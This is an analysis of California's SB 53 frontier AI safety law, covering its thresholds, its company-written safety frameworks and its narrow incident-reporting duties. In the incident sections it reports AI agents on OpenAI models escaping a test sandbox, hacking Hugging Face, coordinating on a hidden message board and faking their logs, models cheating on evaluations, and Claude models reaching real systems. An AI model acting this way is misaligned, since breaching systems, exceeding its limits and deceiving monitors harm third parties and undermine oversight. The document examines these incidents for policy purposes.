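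SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with high revenue, so it can miss well-funded labs that sell little. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A lab like that could afford many training runs above 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then class it as a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a basic transparency report with details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It would not need a safety framework or have to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's figures, so a company whose sales took off in January would not face the heavier duties until the following year.

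Exempting a developer because it has no revenue is strange in a law about catastrophe, since a lack of customers doesn't make its model safer. A test based on the higher of revenue or spending would close most of this gap and still exempt small firms.

The definition depends on training, not release, so it covers models that a company uses only internally. That was a good choice, because a model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

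Internal models can also be well ahead of public ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If training it took more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic's safety framework must cover it, and the state should receive summaries of any assessment of the risks from using it internally. Anthropic need not publish a report on the model until it releases it. If training took fewer operations, SB 53 requires none of this.

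### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these gaps come from judging each model by its own training run. A company might use what it learns from hundreds of smaller runs to build one efficient model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, it would account for about 1% of that quarter's spending. Much of the money presumably goes to serving customers, but the total is a better indicator of what Anthropic can build than the size of any single run.

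A proposed California ballot measure would create a state commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", which it defines by their scale and by whether they do substantial AI research and development in California (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). A company could not avoid coverage by training more efficiently, but it might by moving its research to another state. A small lab that made a major discovery could also fall below the scale cutoff.

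A company-based law would still need a way to choose which models to cover, because a large developer trains many harmless ones. A simple approach is to require large developers to report on any model more capable than their previous best, and on any model above a compute threshold. This would require them to measure capability, which frontier developers already do for their own purposes.

In November, California Governor Newsom's administration proposed going further, with baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". This would remove most of the arguments about thresholds. It would also seem to abandon SB 53's aim of not burdening smaller companies, unless the standards for them were very light.

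### The case for a crude line

A compute threshold lets a developer predict before training whether the law will cover its model. The developer can estimate the total compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, without a lawyer's opinion on whether the model is dangerous. A startup using a hundredth of the limit knows immediately that the law does not apply. A capability test can't give the same certainty, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and by then the developer may already be using it. Companies might also avoid testing for abilities that would bring legal duties.

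Bommasani and colleagues accepted that thresholds are imperfect but necessary. Their 2025 report for California advised the state to set up ways to change the threshold values over time and, if needed, to replace the measure they are based on.

These advantages justify a simple compute threshold, but not its current level. The compute threshold and the revenue test each exempt small firms from SB 53's heavier duties. California could therefore lower the compute threshold for large developers alone, as Anthropic suggested, without adding any duties for startups. Large developers would have more paperwork, some of it about models that turn out to be harmless. They could easily handle it, and the added burden seems small because the act mostly requires disclosure.

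### Can the definitions keep up?

Because the definitions may become outdated, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consult academics, industry and others, consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify as long as companies keep their compute totals private.

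The department can only recommend changes to the definition. The legislature has to pass them in a new bill, and the governor has to sign it. The legislature could act on a recommendation made on January 1, 2027 in that year's session, and the new definition would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. At sixfold annual progress, a threshold that was right when the department proposed it would be six times too high when it took effect. Legislators could avoid some of the delay by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs two-thirds of both houses. They could also account for expected progress in the law, for example by having the threshold fall by a set proportion every year unless they voted to stop it.

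Earlier proposals would have made the definitions faster to update. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, and the bill text on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, shows that a new board would have had to approve the agency's regulations. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definition of a large developer by regulation. The final act leaves those updates to the legislature, which makes the rules more predictable for companies but slower to correct.

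Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reported on December 9 that California lawmakers wanted to revisit SB 53, less than a year after it took effect and three weeks before the department's first recommendations were due.

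## Does publishing a safety framework oblige a developer to reduce risk?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. The act therefore obliges a company to reduce risk only as far as the company has promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written one document to comply with the law and kept their more ambitious commitments in another, which the law may not cover.

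### What a company has to publish

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, according to the text in AGORA. Three concern dangerous models directly: how the developer defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The other seven are outside standards and best practices, third-party assessors, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use.

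None of the ten items sets a minimum standard that the company has to meet. For example, a company must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but it would meet that requirement by stating that it rarely uses third parties.

The transparency report must appear no later than the model. In it, a large developer must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It can include this summary in its system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

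A "substantially modified" version of an existing model needs a report too. But one of the ten framework topics is how the developer decides which changes are substantial, so the developer has some say in when reports are required. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* raises the opposite worry, that a developer might have to report on changes made by third parties. This seems unlikely, because the duty applies to a developer that deploys the modified version.

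### Could a company promise nothing?

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A document with no protocols would not fit that definition, and courts must read the act liberally to carry out its purposes. ARI therefore went slightly too far in its 2025 brief when it argued that nothing in the act would stop a big company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant.

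A company has to promise something, but it could promise very little, such as one short test before each release and a few modest safeguards if the result is alarming.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements sets another limit. If a company's tests reveal a serious danger, it cannot tell the public that the danger is trivial. The ban covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including those in blog posts and voluntary policies. But a company can comply by accurately describing weak precautions. And a promise about future precautions is not false just because the company later changes its mind. The attorney general would probably have to show that the company misrepresented its practices or intentions when it made the promise.

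ARI's other complaint, that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated framework, is correct. The act also gives the company 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its justification, so it could weaken its framework on June 1, release a model on June 10 and publish both documents on July 1. The attorney general might argue that the company still had to comply with the published version on June 10, and a court would have to settle the point. The act sets no standard for the justification, so saying that competitors don't do the same might be enough.

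Readers may also struggle to notice changes to a framework. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what they had revised. It found that revisions are hard to follow in the public record and that the gaps in that record are not random. SB 53 does not require companies to mark their changes or keep old versions online. The law relies on publicity, but customers and journalists can't punish a company for weakening its framework if they don't notice the change.

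### The case for letting companies write the rules

The main defense of SB 53 is that nobody yet knows what the right safety rules are. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain in their Carnegie report that the act lets companies design their own practices because they have much of the technical expertise. John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, has also defended the act's lack of prescription as a strength.

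The speed at which AI changes is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring a result. A list of required tests from 2023 would have been designed for chatbots and missed much of what matters about agents that work alone for hours. A duty to "take reasonable care" does not go out of date, although companies may fairly complain that they don't know what it means.

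Another defense of SB 53 is that disclosure exposes companies with poor practices. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, argues that the act makes official what careful developers already did and compels transparency from the rest, and gives xAI as an example of a company whose safety testing had been opaque. But xAI already had a framework, and is one of twelve developers listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For companies that already had frameworks, SB 53 mostly added a duty to follow them.

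The duty to follow a published framework is the best part of SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the act, it stressed that developers would have to keep the commitments in their frameworks or face fines. This could matter in cases like xAI's. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that, a week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if it had been, the attorney general could have built a case by comparing the model's score with the framework's limit.

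Making a safety framework legally enforceable also gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of it. A company that breaks an ambitious voluntary promise faces some embarrassment, but it could be sued for breaking the same promise in a legal framework. A cautious lawyer would advise keeping the framework vague and putting the ambitious promises somewhere else.

### What companies published in 2026

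For years, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. Anthropic says this framework builds on its existing practices, sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is, and describes its approach to mitigations. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, finds it much less substantial than the voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers.

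In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and dropped the commitment to pause. SB 53's duty to justify changes probably did not apply, because Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic staff explained the change anyway. Holden Karnofsky said that the original policy, which he had helped design, created heavy pressure to declare models free of dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations are fairly good arguments for a rule that binds every company equally, which SB 53 does not provide.

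The new policy is weaker in some ways, but it also includes a safety roadmap, risk reports and a procedure for outside review of those reports. Anthropic revised it again on April 2 and had reached version 3.4 by July 8, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). A company that revises its policy this often may be learning quickly, but outsiders can't rely much on any particular version.

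OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, serves both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level. SB 53 makes that commitment enforceable in California, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It estimates risks in tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. For Europe only, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model if it learns that the model is riskier than it had thought, and to draw up a plan to fix any failure to follow the code.

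Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode that it said ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run more. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model from the start. If so, and if the model was above the compute threshold, its transparency report was seven days late.

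Overall, the legal frameworks of 2026 covered more risks than the voluntary ones but committed companies to less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of such frameworks uncertain and notes that they rarely set numerical limits on risk of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of having walked back or worked around its commitments within two years.

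OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model is some evidence on the other side. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. A safety law should lead to decisions like this, but crediting SB 53 with this one would be a guess. The federal government clearly caused other delays that year. In June, it restricted Anthropic's Mythos models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

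### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

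OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its policy's wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, OpenAI had also admitted that it had no robust way to test for this ability. The dispute shows that a company can benefit from unclear wording in its own policy.

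The September complaint is more serious because it concerns the framework OpenAI wrote for the law. That framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project found no published risk tier in any of these categories for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk.

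OpenAI has a reasonable defense on some points. Its framework does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. The framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is also not covered by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. For cyber risk, OpenAI's published evaluations contain much of what a reader would want to know.

The lack of a published loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain. OpenAI's framework says that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. SB 53 also requires a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the framework. If OpenAI did the assessment, it should have published a summary, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category to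 fill the gap. OpenAI could answer that it tests whether models can improve themselves, but that covers only part of the risk. The good-faith exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it applies only to false statements.

This part of the complaint looks strong, but winning the case would not necessarily make OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI could comply by publishing the missing assessments, even if they showed that Astra was dangerous. For future models, it could also rewrite the framework to promise less.

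### What a duty to reduce risk would add

Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough". An alternative is a substantive duty, which would let someone other than the developer decide whether its precautions were good enough. SB 1047 had one, and so did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described that version as barring the release of models that posed certain risks, but later amendments removed the ban. The EU's AI Act also has a substantive duty.

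Of SB 53 and New York's original bill, only New York's would have made some releases illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes SB 53 as more prescriptive, which is true of the paperwork it requires.

| | What the developer must do | What a court or regulator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Follow its own framework | Did the company do what it wrote? |
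| **SB 1047** | Take reasonable care, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Were the precautions as good as a careful developer's? |
| **RAISE Act as first passed** | Have appropriate safeguards, and not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Was the risk of this release unreasonable? |
| **EU AI Act** | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Were the assessment and the safeguards adequate? |

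Reasonable care is a familiar standard in American law. In a 1947 decision, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would halve the chance that a model causes $10 billion in damage. If that chance is 1%, the safeguard prevents $50 million in expected damage, so a careful developer would add it. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $5 million, which doesn't justify the cost. For a new frontier model, nobody can reliably tell 1% from 0.1%, so two honest experts could give a court opposite answers. This is the strongest point in favor of criticism like that in *More on SB 53*, which calls SB 1047's rules "vague and impossible to comply with".

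SB 1047 listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that skipped a cheap test that all its rivals ran would have trouble defending itself. A court could still find against a company whose rivals were just as careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. The bill's duty of care would have been most useful against companies that clearly could have done better, and least useful where the whole field was unsure what to do.

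New York's original ban was simpler, but its definition of critical harm had a weakness. Harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Because mass attacks are rare, a developer could argue that no particular attack was a "probable" consequence of its release, even if its safeguards were poor. The ban would have been stronger against a model that caused harm by acting alone.

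The EU relies more on a regulator than on courts. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. The code also lets companies write their own frameworks and decide what level of risk is acceptable. But a signatory must send its framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can find the company's safeguards inadequate under the act. The developer can challenge a decision in court, where judges would have the specialized office's work to review. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

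The safety framework OpenAI publishes is its whole framework under California's SB 53, but for the EU, OpenAI describes the same document as a public summary of a fuller one. European regulators can therefore see more than Californians can, and they can object to what they see.

A compromise would keep company-written frameworks but set a minimum for them. In August, ARI (2026) proposed this for federal law, with government standards that define an adequate framework. Gallagher compares the idea to financial accounting, where companies follow rules written by an expert nonprofit under a federal regulator's supervision. No such body exists for AI safety, and setting one up would take time, but the companies may not resist the general idea. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting.

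California could make a smaller change much sooner by requiring a company to publish any weakening of its framework 30 days before it takes effect, instead of within 30 days afterward. The company would still write its own rules, but officials would have a month to object before the next release.

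## Do the reporting duties catch serious incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. One of the act's aims, stated in the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is to keep the authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The act did not cover this incident mainly because its definition of a critical safety incident usually requires someone to have already been hurt.

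### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report four kinds of event involving its frontier models:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
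- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The catastrophic risk clause has the highest threshold, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

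These thresholds don't consistently reflect how serious an incident is. If a company lost control of a model and one person broke an arm as a result, the company would have to report it. If the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's data and hurt nobody, the company would not have to report it unless the deception clause applied. If foreign spies stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, its developer would not have to tell the state until somebody was injured, which would be too late for the warning to be of much use.

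In July 2025, a broader draft of the bill required companies to report thefts or unauthorized changes of model weights that could lead to safety risks, as the San Francisco Public Press reports. An amendment on September 5, a week before the Assembly passed the bill, limited this to cases of injury or death. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the late amendments attached the same condition to loss of control. The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also includes unauthorized access to weights that damages property. That definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't affect what companies must report.

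Wiener described the bill as much broader than its final clause. His press release on the California Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, without mentioning injuries. A reader of that release would have expected the state to be told about the Hugging Face attack. Legislative staff have described the duty too narrowly. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the attack, described the duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, but left out deception.

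### Deadlines and confidentiality

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If an escaped model is about to shut down a hospital's equipment but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has no duty under SB 53 to warn anybody unless the deception clause applies.

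New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both also have a 24-hour rule for imminent danger. But all three states define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The shorter deadlines therefore get reports to officials sooner, but they don't expand which incidents must be reported.

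When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's word "discovering" could mean learning of an event or realizing that it meets the legal definition, and a slow investigation could put weeks between the two. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed this problem by starting its 72 hours when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Hochul signed the act, her office described the final deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident had occurred, which would give the company more control over the date. If a company learned of an event on June 1 and decided on June 20 that it qualified, 72 hours from that decision would end on June 23, while California's 15 days, counted from June 1, would have ended on June 16.

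The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list some of what officials would still want to know about an attack like the one on Hugging Face: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

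These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature explained that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But the act does not require a developer to warn the victim of an incident or other companies with the same weakness. The state must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets and security before it forwards a report to other parts of government.

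### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could test how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The Assembly's background paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

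Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own on July 21. At an August 10 hearing, OpenAI told legislators it had found no evidence that the agents had accessed its own customers' data, or Hugging Face's customer data on a broad scale, according to a CalMatters transcript.

At that hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the attack under the law until the company finished investigating.

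The loss-of-control clause comes closest to covering the attack. The act does not define loss of control, but any ordinary meaning of the phrase would include models leaving a sealed test and attacking another company while their developer fails to stop them. However, the clause only covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury", and the attack hurt nobody. The clause on model weights has the same condition, so it would not have applied even if the agents had stolen weights.

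The incident did too little harm to fall under the catastrophic risk clause. The conduct matched causes listed in the act, which include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But there were no deaths or serious injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The remaining clause covers deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it might apply but doubted that every part of it did. For example, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published an investigation that resolves much of this uncertainty. According to Mission Local's account, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board, 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever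 relies on it.

The act's exception for evaluations does not seem to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it expressly does. The exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception used to get around the developer's controls, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED describes another test that is much closer to the exception, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet. Even in that case, it is debatable whether the exception covers the extra step.

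Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial harm and fell far short of mass casualties. But the clause is about the risk an incident reveals, so the limited harm should not decide whether this one qualifies. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an unsupervised attack on a real company and their developer did not stop them, which is evidence that a much larger attack is possible. OpenAI could answer that these models lacked the safeguards of its public ones, and that the act gives no baseline for measuring an increase.

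On the evidence available by September, OpenAI probably should have reported the attack under the deception clause. METR and Redwood had not yet published when Snow testified, so his answer was easier to defend then. A reporting duty should not depend on such a long argument. A company has 15 days to decide whether several disputed conditions all hold, usually before it has finished investigating, and its lawyers can argue against reporting if they doubt any one of them.

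In this case, the state might not have learned much more from a report than it learned anyway. If OpenAI had discovered the attack on July 13, California's deadline would have been July 28, a week after the company announced it publicly. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on July 16. But OpenAI's announcement was voluntary, and Hugging Face had already gone public. A company would have had much less reason to disclose an attack that its victim never noticed.

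### Other incidents, and the ones nobody notices

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. One of the models involved was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would have made reporting its case optional, however much harm it had done.

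Meta disclosed a similar incident. A day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped a test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either.

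Anthropic had not noticed its three cases, which matters because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery and the act sets no minimum standard for how thoroughly a developer must look for incidents. A large developer's framework has to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but the company chooses the method. Perversely, a company that barely monitors its models will have less to report than one that searches 141,000 logs.

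The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but METR and Redwood could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. It is therefore unclear when OpenAI first knew enough to act. SB 53 also does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when it sees the warning signs but does not understand what they mean.

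The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports this figure as an allegation. The number is hard to interpret on its own because an agent that briefly ignored a limit might count the same as one that attacked a company. The attorney general alleges that some incidents were serious, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases of health information and an attack that gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

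OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that every major lab has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The second claim may well be true, and it is a good reason for the state to want reports from all of them. The attorney general says he learned of the 80 cases from OpenAI during his own investigation, and he has no comparable number for its competitors.

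Some important warnings do not involve an incident. In August, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports should help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge", and Astra fits that description well. But finding a dangerous ability in a test is not a critical safety incident, so the incident-reporting clause did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. The state might have learned of it from OpenAI's confidential summaries on internal use, which can be three months apart.

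### The case for a high threshold

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the act was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. AI agents often misbehave, but usually in trivial ways. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and in one case a model asked to update a web app submitted a screenshot of a fake version instead. If companies had to report every such episode, officials could easily overlook the few serious ones.

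The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the act for "building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". This is a fair argument against strict technical rules but a weaker defense of narrow reporting, because reports of small incidents are one of the main ways to demonstrate a risk before it does great harm.

The reporting burden on companies seems low. If OpenAI had to report 80 incidents a year and each report took an employee a full week, it would need fewer than two full-time employees for the work. SB 53's four-item form would take far less than a week. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a light reporting duty can cover many more kinds of event than a burdensome one.

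A more serious worry is that a wider duty would discourage companies from looking for incidents. Any log Anthropic searched could have contained an incident that it then had to report, explain to regulators and perhaps defend in court. Widening the definition increases that risk for the companies that investigate most carefully. A law could reduce this disincentive by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and by limiting how the state can use a company's prompt and honest report against it.

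American aviation does something like this, with separate systems for serious and lesser events. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, which include substantial damage to an aircraft as well as deaths and serious injuries. They must also report certain dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. For lesser problems, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names and cannot punish the people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 of these reports a year, so an agency can handle many minor reports if it has the staff to read them.

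The NASA system grew out of a near miss. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA airliner on the same approach hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Anthropic did get a warning from another company in 2026, and found its three incidents because OpenAI had announced one. But AI companies still depend on each other's willingness to publicize their failures.

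The comparison with aviation has limits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so removing names from reports does not hide much. Anyone reading an anonymous report about an attack on an AI-hosting platform in July 2026 would know which company it was about. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of crashes which small failures tend to come before large ones. AI regulators lack that record, so they have more reason to collect widely at first and drop categories that turn out to be uninformative. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving an agency the power to make such changes by regulation.

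### Proposals to widen the duty

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

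The monitoring requirement would be an improvement because it would address incidents that a company fails to notice. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is much narrower than the rest of its request. It covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" extends it to some near misses. But it would not cover agents taking over OpenAI's own systems or thieves stealing a model's weights.

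Arnold and Llerena would go further and have companies report theft of model weights and loss of control even when no harm results, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or failures of safety measures. To limit the burden, they suggest a company could send a simple notice while it deals with an incident and a fuller account afterward. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

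Wiener's view of his own law, SB 53, became less favorable over the summer. In July, he told KQED that the law was strong, but he did not consider the work finished. In September, he told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He also joined other legislators that month in calling on frontier companies to slow down.

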